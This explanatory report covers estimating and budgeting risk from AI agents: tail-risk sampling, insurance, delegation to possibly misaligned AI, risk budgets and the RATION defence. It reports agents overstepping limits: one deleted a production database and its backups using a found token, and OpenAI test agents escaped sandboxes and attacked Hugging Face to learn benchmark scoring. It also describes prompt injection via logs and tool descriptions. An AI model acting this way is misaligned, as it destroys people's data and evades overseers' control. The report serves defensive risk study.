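The original method's main weakness was that it mostly measured the probability of one fixed answer, while a model can word the same dangerous information in many ways. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of any harmful answer. They alter the model's internal activations to make it less safe, collect answers from the altered model, and weight each answer by how likely the unaltered model was to give it compared with the altered one. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely to give an answer, that answer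 counts for a thousandth. This needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing, and 500 samples are enough to estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000.

Their results also show that a single clean test can be misleading. The small model Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked once. When asked each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Innocent-looking changes of wording can also greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of answering a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but the most effective of 25 paraphrases raised that chance to 19%. Still, Angell and colleagues could predict the worst case among 70% of their reworded requests fairly accurately from the other 30%.

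The choice of estimation method can depend on which error is worse. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared methods for estimating probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, using very small models. Some methods often found no failures and returned an estimate of zero. The paper's new method often did best when overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, but an older method that tends to overestimate could do better when underestimates were penalized much more. A principal worried about a $1 million harm would probably prefer the older method.

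This work is good evidence that tests can help estimate the chance of events too rare to appear in them. But it relies on the tester knowing which behaviour to look for and on future queries resembling the test queries. Jones and colleagues did not study adversaries who adapt, and their largest extrapolation covered three orders of magnitude. Angell and colleagues' method requires access to the model's weights, which a shop that rents its agent doesn't have. They also tested it only on single replies, while an agent usually causes harm through a series of actions in which each result affects the next step. Nobody can measure near misses for a cause that is absent from the tests, such as an attacker who tampers with the model next year.

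### Gen Re's two urns

The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where the probabilities are known, from uncertainty, where they are not. In August 2026, the reinsurer Gen Re applied his distinction to insurance against cyberattacks and AI failures, illustrating it with two urns of 20 marbles each. One urn holds 1 amber marble and 19 blue ones, so an insurer can set a fair price for a bet on drawing amber. The other is made of frosted glass, and any number of its marbles could be amber, so the insurer cannot price the same bet.

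Gen Re then constructs an insurer with 10,000 policies, each with a premium of $15,000 and a limit of $2 million. The premiums come to $150 million a year. About 2% of customers have an ordinary incident each year, at an average cost of $250,000, so expected claims are

10,000 × 0.02 × $250,000 = $50 million

The insurer has years of records for these incidents, so they belong to the first urn. But 4,000 of the customers use the same AI coding assistant. If someone poisoned its model so that it recommended code with a hidden backdoor, an attacker could hit all 4,000 at once. No insurer has a record of such an event. Gen Re argues that its probability is impossible to estimate, and that only a ceiling remains:

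4,000 × $2 million = $8 billion

The insurer can lower the ceiling by adding to the policy a sub-limit, a smaller maximum for one kind of loss. A sub-limit of $100,000 for losses from shared software lowers the ceiling to $400 million, whatever the probability of those losses.

| Event | Insurer's largest loss | Share of annual premiums |
|---|---|---|
| Shared assistant, no sub-limit | $8 billion | 5,333% |
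| Shared assistant, $100,000 sub-limit | $400 million | 267% |
| Unknown shared software used by all customers, $100,000 sub-limit | $1 billion | 667% |

The third row covers the possibility that the insurer has overlooked something its customers share. The $400 million figure is only as accurate as the insurer's record of what each customer uses, while the $1 billion follows from the contracts alone. The $400 million plus the ordinary claims equals three times the annual premiums, which is about where many reinsurance contracts stop paying.

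The sub-limit protects the insurer but does not make the event less harmful. A customer with a $2 million loss would receive $100,000 and bear the other $1.9 million. Across 4,000 customers, the sub-limit would shift up to $7.6 billion of losses from the insurer back to the policyholders. A principal who buys such a policy should treat the sub-limit as a gap in her cover, because it makes her worst case larger.

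Many statisticians would reject the claim that the second bet has no price, because they think anyone who takes or refuses a bet is acting on a probability, even if they don't admit it. The insurer has $100 million of premiums left after ordinary claims. If it covers the poisoned assistant in full, it loses money on average when the annual chance of the event exceeds 1.25%, even with no running costs. By offering full cover at this premium, it is in effect betting that the chance is lower.

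The objection is reasonable, but a sub-limit is useful even to people who believe that every event has a probability, because their decision no longer depends much on estimating that probability correctly. With the sub-limit, the insurer would lose money on average only if the annual chance of a large loss exceeded 25%. Someone who has no idea whether the chance is 0.1% or 5% can't tell whether full cover is profitable, but can be fairly confident that the limited cover is.

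### Delegating to an AI that may be working against you

A cap can also stop an agent from doing useful work. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) models both this drawback and the protection a cap gives. In the June 2026 version, a designer must decide which patients to treat. A successful treatment is worth +1, a harmful one −1, and no treatment 0. The designer knows what share of each group of patients would benefit, but not which patients. An AI could identify them from further data, but it may be aligned and try to get the best result for the designer, or misaligned and try to get the worst.

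The designer can protect the patients by fixing how many the AI may treat, which is easy to check afterwards, or by limiting the information the AI receives.

In one of the paper's examples, scaled up here to 900 patients, a treatment would help 400 and harm 500. Without the AI, the designer should treat nobody, because treating everyone would give a net result of −100. Suppose the AI gets unlimited information and treats 400 patients. An aligned AI picks the 400 who would benefit, for a result of +400, while a misaligned AI picks 400 who would be harmed, for −400. If the designer allows only 200 treatments, the results are +200 and −200.

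Fudenberg and Liang prove that this pattern is general in their model. As long as the AI's information is unrestricted, every gain in the best case comes with an equal loss in the worst case, so the set of best available combinations, which they call the risk-reward frontier, is a straight line with a slope of −1. A limit on the number of treatments only moves the designer along this line. The shop's daily cap on refunds has much the same effect.

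Limiting the AI's information can improve the trade-off between possible gain and possible loss. Suppose the designer gives the AI only data that can never single out patients with less than a one-in-three chance of benefiting. An aligned AI can then identify at most 150 sure successes, because 250 of the other 750 patients would benefit, which is exactly one third. If the designer allows 150 treatments, the best case is +150. In the worst case, the AI treats 150 patients with the lowest permitted chance of success, so 50 benefit and 100 are harmed, a result of −50. The largest possible gain is now three times the largest possible loss, whereas before they were equal.

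The restriction limits how much the AI may learn about which patients will certainly be harmed, but not about which will certainly benefit. In groups where most patients would benefit, the best restriction is the reverse, because there the AI is useful for finding the few who should not be treated.

The designer should also trust the AI in some groups before others. The paper's example has three age groups, in which 4/9, 7/10 and 1/10 of patients would benefit. A designer who becomes more cautious should withdraw the AI first from the 1/10 group, then from the 7/10 group, and last from the 4/9 group. The AI can add more for a given amount of danger when a group is closer to an even split, because the designer already knows less about the right choice there.

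These results depend on strong assumptions. The AI is either perfectly loyal or perfectly hostile, and in the worst case the unknown facts about the patients are also as unfavourable as possible. The designer decides only once, and so can't learn from the AI's behaviour. The most important assumption is that the designer can choose data whose informativeness has a known limit. This may be possible with a few columns in a table, but it seems very hard with free text. For example, a shop that gives its agent the full text of every complaint can't know what a clever model could infer from it.

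### When the average favours a misaligned agent

The expected-value approach of Herrmann and colleagues supports caution in one respect. They prove that if an agent's aims may differ from the principal's, she should be willing to hand over every possible decision only if the two are nearly perfectly aligned. This is because whenever she would strictly prefer one option to another after learning exactly what the agent believes and wants, the agent must prefer it too. The condition is weaker if the agent shares her aims, but she must still trust its judgement completely. Whenever she learns that it expects an option to yield at least some amount, she must come to expect at least that amount too.

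For a limited range of decisions, the requirement is much weaker, because a capable agent may have access to better options. In one example, Alice can open boxes with uncertain payoffs, and each box is equally likely to come up. Bob has the same beliefs and aims but can open two additional boxes.

| Box | Possible payoffs | Average if opened | Open it? | Who has access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6, 3, 9 | 2 | Yes | Both |
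| 2 | −8, −4, 12 | 0 | Yes (indifferent) | Both |
| 3 | −10, 2, 3 | −1.67 | No | Both |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | Yes | Bob |
| 5 | 5, 5, 5 | 5 | Yes | Bob |

Alice makes 0.67 on average by herself and 1.90 if Bob acts for her. She would still be better off delegating if Bob kept less than 1.23 for himself, although his goals would then differ slightly from hers. (The paper uses a slightly different score, which also penalises missed gains, but the conclusion is the same.) Herrmann and colleagues also point out that even an agent that tries to do as badly as possible can be worth using if its worst option is better than her best.

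The paper illustrates this claim with small examples instead of proving a general theorem, but the logic is sound. In the extreme case, the worst-case rule gives the same answer, because Alice can't do worse by delegating. The usual case is harder, since access to better options tends to bring access to worse ones. An agent that can negotiate with suppliers can get the shop a discount or commit it to a ruinous contract. To calculate the average, the principal needs probabilities for what the agent believes, what it wants and which decisions it will face. The paper also assumes that both sides maximise expected utility, though it says this is rarely true of real AI systems.

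### One decision under three rules

The example of the 900 patients shows how much the choice of rule matters. Fudenberg and Liang use a weighted average of the best and worst cases, with a weight of 5/8 on the worst in their example. A principal who prefers expected values might instead believe that the worst case has a 1% probability and the best case 99%.

| | No AI | AI with limited information | AI with full information |
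|---|---|---|---|
| Best case | 0 | +150 | +400 |
| Worst case | 0 | −50 | −400 |
| Average, with a 1% chance of the worst case | 0 | +148 | +392 |
| Weighted result, with 5/8 on the worst case | 0 | +25 | −100 |

Each rule leads to a different column. The worst-case rule favours not using the AI, the weighted rule favours limited information, and the average favours full information.

A designer who gives the worst case a weight of 5/8 makes the same choices as someone who thinks it has a 62.5% chance of happening, though the model treats the weight as a matter of preference. A critic can fairly ask why anyone should act as if disaster were that likely. The best answer is that nobody has shown the true probability to be 1%, and that a misaligned AI that recognises tests could pass all of them.

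The principal doesn't need an accurate probability in this example, because full information has the higher average unless the chance of the worst case exceeds about 42%, and many people would feel confident that it doesn't. That confidence is much harder to justify when the possible loss is far larger than the gain. If a task saves the shop $1 and could cause a $1 million harm, the shop breaks even when the probability of harm is one in a million, and it would take 3 million tasks without harm to show that the probability is below that. The dispute between the two approaches is therefore mostly about rare, very large losses, and the average is the better guide for common and moderate ones.

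The main objection to worst-case rules is that they forbid almost all delegation. In Fudenberg and Liang's model, a designer who gives full weight to the worst case distrusts the AI in every group. The same reasoning would rule out hiring an employee or handing a parcel to a courier.

Doing without the agent has a worst case too. An employee with the same login can also pay out $5,000 a day in false refunds. If the shop compares the agent with that employee, rather than with a world where nothing goes wrong, the worst cases are equal and the shop can choose by the average outcome. This comparison helps only when the two have the same reach. An agent that can send 10,000 messages in a morning has a larger worst-case loss than any employee.

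A principal can also set a limit on the worst case instead of minimising it. She rules out every option whose worst case exceeds that limit and chooses the one with the best average from the rest. If the designer could accept a result of −100 but not −400, this rule would select the AI with limited information. The rule allows plenty of delegation, but it requires a ceiling on the possible loss from each option. The agent's promises to customers have no such ceiling, so the shop would have to stop the agent from making them or rely on a probability it can't test.

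## Giving agents a limited budget of risk

A limit on the worst-case loss from each decision doesn't limit what an agent can lose over thousands of decisions. Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *RATION*, describe an agent with permission to restart a computer service. An attacker plants an instruction in a log the agent reads, and the agent restarts the service over and over. Every restart is within its permissions, yet the service stays down. A yes-or-no permission can't prevent this, because it allows the hundredth restart just as it allowed the first.

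A risk budget limits the total instead. The principal chooses a measure of loss, a period and an allowance. Each action uses up part of the allowance, and when too little remains for the next action, the system refuses it, replaces it with something safer or asks a person. The shop's cap of $5,000 a day is a simple risk budget.

With a budget, the principal doesn't have to approve or ban each kind of action in advance. The shop can let its agent pay a few refunds above $200 before the budget stops it. Some honest customers would go unpaid if the shop banned these refunds, and a faulty agent could issue hundreds of them if there were no limit.

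### What a budget can limit

Budgets differ in what they count, and an allowance that is strict in one unit can be very loose in another.

| What the budget limits | What an action uses up | Example for the shop | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | Probability of harm × mean loss | $1,500 a month, at about 30 cents a case | A rare disaster uses up very little |
| Tail loss | What it adds to the average of the worst 5% of months | $10,000 of expected shortfall a month | The shop must know which losses occur together |
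| Total exposure | The most it could cost | $5,000 a day, with each refund counted in full | Safe and risky refunds of the same size count equally |
| Number of failures | One unit for each failure, after it happens | 22 harmful cases a month | A $50 mistake counts as much as a $5,000 fraud |

An action with a one-in-a-million chance of causing $1 million in harm uses $1 of an expected-loss budget but $1 million of an exposure budget, so the shop would allow it under the first and refuse it under the second.

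Budgets for failures come from site reliability engineering, which Google developed to run large online services. If a service aims to answer 99.9% of requests correctly, the other 0.1% is its error budget. Engineers can release new features until the budget runs out, and then they work on reliability instead.

The shop's agent causes harm in 0.3% of its 5,000 monthly cases, or 15 a month on average. If the shop set the error budget at 15, the agent would exceed it by chance in 43% of months. With a budget of 22, false alarms occur in only 3% of months, and if the rate of harm doubled, the agent would exceed the budget in about nine months out of ten. An error budget is therefore a good way to detect that an agent is getting worse, but it gives little protection against one very large loss, because the count rises only after the loss has happened.

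*Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) proposes limiting a coding agent by three budgets together, for money, risk and human attention. The attention budget matters because, if every refused action goes to an employee, the employee's time can run out before the risk budget does. The risk budget is harder to apply because it combines expected damage, reversibility, the reach of a failure and use of the error budget, which have no common unit. The proposal is conceptual and comes with no data.

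### Choosing a measure of tail loss

A budget for tail loss needs a measure that still works when a company adds agents. Suppose a company has two agents, each with an independent 4% chance of losing $100,000 in a month.

| | One agent | Sum of the two separate figures | The pair together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $4,000 | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| 95% value at risk | $0 | $0 | $100,000 |
| 95% expected shortfall | $80,000 | $160,000 | $103,200 |
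| Maximum loss | $100,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |

Each agent's value at risk is zero because 4% is below the 5% threshold. But the chance that at least one of them causes a loss is

1 − 0.96² = 7.84%

which is above 5%, so the pair's value at risk is $100,000. For the expected shortfall, the worst 5% of months consist of the 0.16% in which both agents cause a loss and another 4.84% in which one does:

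(0.0016 × $200,000 + 0.0484 × $100,000) / 0.05 = $103,200

Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, set out conditions that a sensible measure should meet. Applied to agents, they are:

- If one agent loses at least as much as another in every outcome, its risk is at least as high.
- A certain extra loss of $1,000 raises the risk by $1,000.
- Doubling every loss doubles the risk.
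- Two agents together have no more risk than the sum of their separate risks.

A measure that meets all four conditions is coherent. Expected loss, expected shortfall and maximum loss are coherent, but value at risk fails the last condition. A company that checked each agent's value at risk separately could approve 20 of these agents, because each has a value at risk of zero. Together, the 20 agents have a 56% chance of causing at least one loss in a given month, and their combined value at risk is $200,000.

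Separate allowances for expected shortfall don't have this problem. If the company allows each of the two agents $80,000, their combined expected shortfall can't exceed $160,000, even if they always fail in the same month.

### Dividing a total among agents

The sum of the separate figures is a safe limit but often too high. The pair's expected shortfall is only $103,200, and to divide that total between the agents, a company needs to know how much each contributes. The standard method is Euler allocation, which Tasche (2007) describes in *Capital Allocation to Business Units and Sub-Portfolios*. It assigns each agent the rate at which the total would rise if that agent's losses grew slightly. These amounts add up to the total, by Euler's theorem, for any risk measure that doubles when all losses double.

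For expected shortfall, an agent's share is its own average loss within the worst 5% of outcomes for all the agents together. Suppose agent A has a 4% chance of losing $100,000 and agent B, independently, a 4% chance of losing $50,000. The worst 5% of months then consist of three parts:

| Outcome | Share of all months | A's loss | B's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cause a loss | 0.16% | $100,000 | $50,000 |
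| Only A does | 3.84% | $100,000 | $0 |
| Only B does (part of these months) | 1.00% | $0 | $50,000 |

Averaging each column over the 5% gives

A: (0.0016 + 0.0384) × $100,000 / 0.05 = $80,000

B: (0.0016 + 0.0100) × $50,000 / 0.05 = $11,600

The total is $91,600. By itself, B would have an expected shortfall of $40,000. Its share is much lower because most of its losses fall outside the company's worst months.

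B can still lose $50,000, because its share does not limit its losses. The share also depends on the other agent. If the company retired A, B's share would rise from $11,600 to $40,000 even though B had not changed. A company that uses Euler allocation therefore has to recalculate every agent's share whenever it adds or removes an agent.

### Risk budgets for secret documents

The idea of rationing risk when granting access is older than AI agents. In 2004, JASON, an independent group of scientists who advise the US government, published a report on access to secret information. According to the Federation of American Scientists (2004), the report concluded that "the present system of classification, clearances, and access protection is broken."

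A classification label depends on how much damage disclosure could do. JASON wanted to judge each transaction instead by the chance that it would compromise the information, The Washington Times (2004) reported. Showing a cleared person a document once on a secure screen ("soft access") is less risky than giving them a paper copy ("hard access"), though the document's label is the same. In the terms used for agents, a label covers only severity, and JASON wanted to add probability.

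JASON also argued against minimising risk. Its report, as quoted in Reason's *Open-Source National Security*, recommends sharing as much information as possible within an acceptable level of risk, so that risk rises to "its tolerable maximum (but no higher)". The old rules kept intelligence from police and firefighters who needed it. The same reasoning applies to a shop whose agent refuses legitimate refunds while most of its allowance remains unused.

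Someone still has to set the total budget and divide it. *Risk Adaptive Information Flow Based Access Control*, a patent application by IBM researchers (Cheng, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2011; filed 2007), proposes fixing an organisation's overall risk tolerance and allocating it among its members. *Trading in Risk* (Molloy, Cheng and Rohatgi, 2008; earlier version issued as an IBM report, 2007) calls where to take risk and how much to take core open problems, and proposes using markets to determine an organisation's tolerance. *MarketNet* put prices on computing resources and gave users budgets, which limited an attacker to what the available budget could buy.

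Du and colleagues say that this work remained mostly conceptual, perhaps because ordinary permissions worked well enough for people. Most employees act in good faith, fear punishment and work at a limited speed. A principal can't count on any of these with an agent.

### Chen's Actuarial Action Interface

Chen, whose seven classes of action appear above, has built a budget for agents called the Actuarial Action Interface. The agent never holds the login to the database or payment system. It only proposes actions, and separate software handles each proposal in three steps:

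1. **Quote.** The software translates the proposal into a standard form, looks up the safe default for that class of action, and estimates a price. It adds a safety margin to get the reserve, which is the amount the action will use up. Nothing outside the software changes yet.
2. **Bind.** If the remaining budget covers the reserve, the software deducts it and issues a token for this one action. Otherwise it carries out the safe default or passes the request to a person. Two agents that share a budget can't both spend the same remainder.
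3. **Commit.** The program that carries out actions accepts the token only if the action, the contract and the relevant data are still the same as when the software quoted the price. If an order has changed in the meantime, the agent needs a new quote.

The price compares the action with its safe default:

price = risk(loss if the agent acts) − risk(loss under the safe default)

Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, a companion paper, mostly uses the entropic risk measure:

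risk(L) = (1/γ) × ln E(e^(γL))

A higher γ means more caution. With γ at 0.001 per dollar, a refund with a 1% chance of losing $5,000 has a risk of $906, although its expected loss is $50. If the safe default is to draft the refund for approval, and the delay is certain to cost $30 in lost goodwill, the price is $906 − $30 = $876. The principal fixes the safe default in advance, because an operator who chose it afterwards could pick one that made the price look low.

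The entropic measure isn't coherent, because risk doesn't grow in proportion to the loss. A 1% chance of losing $2,500 has a risk of $106, but doubling the loss to $5,000 makes the risk 8.5 times as large. Euler shares are therefore not guaranteed to add up to the total. Chen accepts this because the measure is consistent over time. If one plan will look at least as safe as another tomorrow, whatever happens today, it also looks at least as safe now. Repeated calculations of expected shortfall can fail this test, which is a problem for a budget that an agent uses step by step.

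Chen also proves that adding up a customer's payments, the remedy for refunds split into coupons, removes any saving from the split. In the stress test, the reserve depends on the customer's total so far, E:

reserve used so far = 1.5 × (E − 50), or zero if E is below 50

A single $500 refund uses up 675 of the agent's risk budget. Ten $50 coupons also use up 675, because the first uses none and each of the other nine uses 75. A budget of 500 would therefore block the refund but still let the agent issue seven of the coupons. To prevent this, Chen has the software calculate the total for the whole bundle before it releases any part, which requires knowing that the coupons belong together.

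#### What the guarantee covers

If every reserve is large enough to cover the extra loss its action causes, total losses can't exceed the budget. Chen requires this to hold with a stated probability, such as 95%, and divides the remaining 5% evenly among the actions. In a run of 100 actions, each reserve must therefore have at least a 99.95% chance of covering its action's extra loss. Chen assumes that the reserves meet this standard and leaves testing that assumption to later work.

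Even if they do meet it, the guarantee, like value at risk, ignores the size of losses rarer than its threshold. An action with a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $1 million satisfies the 99.95% standard with a reserve of zero. The entropic formula is much stricter, and with γ at 0.001 the charge would be about $991,000. Protection against a rare disaster therefore comes from the pricing formula rather than the guarantee, and only if the estimate includes the disaster.

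#### Results in four environments

Chen ran the system in four environments. Three of them replayed recorded proposals under different budgets, so any difference came from the budget, not the model. Two of these used records from τ-bench, a public test of customer-service agents. The main result is the reserve needed for the software to allow half of what the agent proposed, usually with more powerful actions given more weight.

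| Environment | Material | Reserve needed to let through half |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds | 5 simulated scenarios | 289 |
| Online retail | 30 recorded runs | 576 |
| Airline bookings | 30 recorded runs | 1,014 |
| Database changes | 360 recorded runs | 6,457 |

The highest figure, 6,457, is 22 times the lowest. Chen attributes the order to irreversibility, since a shop can limit a refund but may not recover a deleted table. That is plausible, but the reserves depend on the losses Chen assumed for each environment, so the spread was not measured in real businesses. The highest figure is also uncertain, because elsewhere the paper puts it above 8,000, the largest budget tested. That would make it at least 28 times the lowest.

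The refund simulation gives the best evidence that a budget can do better than a yes-or-no rule:

| Limit | Share let through | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|
| Budget of 100 | 20% | $13 |
| Budget of 400 | 63% | $52 |
| Budget of 700 | 77% | $147 |
| Budget of 1,000 | 100% | $302 |
| Fixed cap on each action, no budget | 75% | $287 |

A budget of 700 let through slightly more of the agent's authority than the fixed cap did, with about half the loss. The last 37% of that authority accounted for more than 80% of the loss that occurred without limits. The five scenarios are invented, so they can't establish that other shops would see the same pattern, but they illustrate why a partial allowance can be worth having.

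#### The live database test

Chen then connected three models to a real database. One task was to retire a table that looked unused but was still needed, and the other was to clean up old rows. With a budget of 500, the software prevented the whole loss ($1,350 for the table and $700 for the rows) in all 30 runs.

This result is less impressive than it sounds, because a budget of 500 amounted to a ban on deleting the table, which required a reserve of about 6,359. When Chen raised the budget to 6,500, gpt-4.1-mini and gpt-5.4-mini deleted the table in all five runs each. DeepSeek-V3.1 deleted it in two of five runs and never proposed doing so in the other three. The budget only determined whether the agent could delete the table and had no effect on whether it understood that the table was needed.

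The models also reacted differently to refusal. With the budget of 500, they submitted between 1.0 and 2.4 further priced proposals on average after the first refusal. The most persistent model on one task was the least persistent on the other, so the test doesn't identify a model that is more persistent in general. Five runs for each combination would also be too few to do that reliably.

### RATION

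Du and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Perplexity, designed RATION mainly to stop attacks that hide instructions in material an agent reads. RATION combines yes-or-no rules with running totals.

Before a task starts, a language model extracts any limits from the user's request. "Email the quote to Alice" restricts the recipient, "at most $200 per transfer" limits each action, and "send no more than three emails" limits the total. The model also assigns the request to a category of similar tasks. RATION uses past runs in that category to set a list of permitted tools and three thresholds, for the number of tool calls, the number of calls that change data or contact outsiders, and the amount of text processed. By default, each threshold is the level that 95% of past runs stayed below.

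Conventional software then checks every tool call and blocks any that breaks one of the user's limits or uses a tool that isn't on the list. If a call would exceed a threshold, the software holds it, asks the agent to reconsider, and multiplies the threshold by 1.5. The agent may then propose the same call again. A threshold of 10 calls rises to 113 after six warnings, so these thresholds slow an agent down but never stop it permanently. Only the limits from the user's request work like a budget that runs out.

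Du and colleagues tested RATION on four sets of simulated tasks, using GPT-5.4 for DTap, the hardest, and the older GPT-4.1 for the rest.

| Test set | Successful attacks, without → with RATION | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTap | 38.7% → 16.5% | 65.7% → 69.1% | 80.7% → 80.4% |
| AgentDyn | 53.7% → 1.4% | 55.1% → 57.3% | 68.3% → 63.3% |
| AgentDojo | 62.5% → 0.0% | 58.2% → 76.9% | 86.0% → 83.6% |
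| ASB | 46.8% → 0.0% | 47.5% → 59.0% | 77.8% → 80.0% |

These results are strong, particularly because the agents remained useful. On DTap, a defence that filters the agent's tools reduced successful attacks further, to 11.2%, but the agent completed only 27.3% of its tasks under attack.

They are weaker evidence for budgets as such. When Du and colleagues switched on the controls one after another, most of the improvement came from the yes-or-no rules:

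| Controls switched on so far | Successful attacks, DTap (telecom tasks) | Successful attacks, AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3% | 53.7% |
| User's limits on single actions | 17.2% | 22.4% |
| User's limits on totals | 14.7% | 9.1% |
| List of permitted tools | 6.4% | 5.9% |
| Thresholds from past runs | 6.4% | 1.4% |

The two kinds of running total account for about a third of the reduction on AgentDyn and 7% of the reduction on the telecom tasks. A different order could change these shares, but the most useful control was probably a simple one, such as allowing email only to the person the user named.

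Running totals may matter more when no attacker is involved. In another test, a web page the user had asked for was missing. Agents without protection behaved unsafely in 83.3% of runs, for example by probing other addresses. The best of the other defences reduced this to 25.0%, while RATION reduced it to zero and still completed every task in which no error occurred.

### Where budgets go wrong

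A risk budget is only as accurate as the risk estimates behind it. After three months without a fraud, the shop would estimate an average loss of about 15 cents a case instead of 30. A budget of $1,500 would then allow 10,000 cases with a true expected loss of nearly $3,000. The error was larger in one of Chen's stress tests. When the agent sent a command to delete a table through a general-purpose tool, the software classed it as an ordinary outside commitment and counted it as 230 instead of 1,000, so the deletion fitted within a budget of 500. Chen fixed this by having the software check the command itself, but the fix covers only the patterns in the test.

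Errors in the risk estimates may not cancel out, either. An agent trying to finish its task within a risk budget has a reason to choose the route with the lowest estimated risk, which may be one whose risk the principal has underestimated. A fraudster who learns the estimates can search for such routes deliberately. JASON's advice to raise risk to the tolerable maximum is therefore dangerous when the estimates are uncertain, because an organisation that plans to use its whole allowance has no room for error. Exposure is a good measure to use where there are few records, because it counts each refund at its full value and so needs no probability.

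The most practical complaint is that a spent budget stops useful work. Chen's software doesn't return a reserve after an action turns out well. With a budget of 2,000 for one customer and the formula above, two correct $500 refunds use up 1,425, and the software has to hold back a third refund even if the customer is entitled to it. Returning the reserves at once would be risky, because fraud may be discovered weeks after the payment. Chen leaves updating prices and reserves from experience to future work.

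RATION's softer thresholds avoid a complete stop, but they may also reduce the share of tasks completed. On AgentDyn, adding them lowered the share completed under attack from 63.6% to 57.3%. The margins of error are wide, and on the telecom tasks the share rose slightly. A principal who needs a guarantee has to accept refusals, because a system that never refuses can only give warnings. The shop could reduce the conflict by keeping a separate allowance for urgent work, so that small goodwill payments in the morning don't prevent a large refund in the afternoon.

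More careful pricing doesn't help with losses that the budget leaves out. In Chen's system, reading data uses up none of the reserve. RATION's thresholds count a call that sends out the whole customer file the same as one that sends a thank-you note, unless the user's request or the list of tools rules out sending the file. In one attack on RATION, a false billing rule in a tool's description made the agent tell a customer that a bill of $75.89 was $80.00. No limit applied because the agent used the right tool with the right customer number. Protecting the tool descriptions from tampering reduced the success rates of the two most effective attacks from 12.0% and 15.7% to 1.2% each. However, the agent's answers still didn't count towards any limit.

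A principal can add a budget for each kind of loss that matters, such as customer files read or messages sent, and a company with many agents could also limit the total number of irreversible actions they take. RATION already tracks each of its quantities separately instead of combining them into a score, so an agent can't exceed its email limit by making fewer tool calls. Like the limits on access, these budgets don't limit actions that bypass the software enforcing them.

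## Whether access limits hold in practice

In 2026 several agents got past the software meant to limit them, or found that the limit wasn't there. These incidents are the best public evidence of how the conditions a worst-case bound depends on can fail.

### PocketOS and a token for everything

PocketOS makes software for car rental companies and kept its database with Railway, a firm that hosts other companies' software and data. According to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API*, a coding agent (Cursor, reportedly running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6) deleted that database on 24 April 2026 while working on a staging environment, a separate copy for trying out changes. Nobody had told it to do this. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the agent saw deletion as a reasonable step towards fixing an unrelated problem.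 It found an access token on the developer's machine and used it to delete the volume that held the live database. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the volume's backups.

PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, PocketOS's founder says the company would never have stored the token if it had known what else it could do. Railway offers tokens for one project, one workspace or a whole account, and this one gave access to everything in the account, not just the domain settings PocketOS intended. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process didn't make the choice of token type obvious.

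A second protection, a 48-hour window to undo a volume's deletion, applied only to deletions made through Railway's dashboard. A request sent directly to Railway's programming interface deleted the volume immediately. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation is meant to prevent this kind of gap. Railway knew about the gap. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on its help forum from before the policy changed, a customer who had lost a volume learned that the window covered only dashboard deletions.

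Reports of the recovery differ mainly because they date from different times. PocketOS's founder wrote that Railway kept a volume's backups in the same volume and that the newest copy he could recover was three months old. After 30 hours he still didn't know whether Railway could restore the rest. Abdelwahab, writing later, explains that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable, but that Railway also keeps offsite copies for disasters such as a data centre failure. Railway recovered all the data, so the remaining loss was the disruption to PocketOS and its customers.

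PocketOS couldn't have counted those offsite copies in a worst-case estimate, because it didn't know it could rely on them.

A week after the incident, Railway (2026) announced that deletions through the programming interface can now also be reversed for 48 hours. Railway also delays deleting the backups. In August, a customer who wanted a volume removed sooner learned from Railway's support bot that the window can't be shortened (*Detached volume cannot be deleted*, 2026). This is inconvenient for the owner, but it should also stop an agent with the owner's full access from permanently deleting a volume right away. The window helps only if someone notices the deletion within 48 hours. A company would notice a missing live database within minutes, but an archive deleted at six on a Friday evening would be permanently lost before anyone came in on Monday.

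### OpenAI's isolated agents

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, using a very difficult benchmark called ExploitGym. It ran the agents in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) without direct internet access. The agents could install software packages through an internal service and were supposed to work separately.

OpenAI assumed that agents could use the package service only to install packages. But many agents shared the service, it had its own internet connection, and it contained flaws that OpenAI didn't know about. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the company had tested and validated the sandbox beforehand.

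In practice, the agents could reach the internet, each other, and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, investigated at OpenAI's offices. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they count about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the benchmark was scored. Agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, and OpenAI (2026) found that they had used four accounts on other companies' services.

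The known damage to Hugging Face was smaller than this access would have allowed. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and no tampering with public models. According to the company's later timeline, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the customer content accessed was five datasets, apparently connected with the benchmarks, plus some operational metadata. Hugging Face rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the credentials, but it can't undo the copying of data, and some private evaluation data had ended up in a public dataset.

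One of the agents first reached the internet on 26 May, but OpenAI didn't connect the activity to Hugging Face until 20 July, 55 days later. An OpenAI team had noticed forbidden internet access later in May. The people who handled an outage of the package service in early July didn't know how significant those signs were, and they repaired the service and let the tests resume. A principal who assumes 8 hours until revocation in a worst-case formula should have a good reason to expect to respond faster than OpenAI did.

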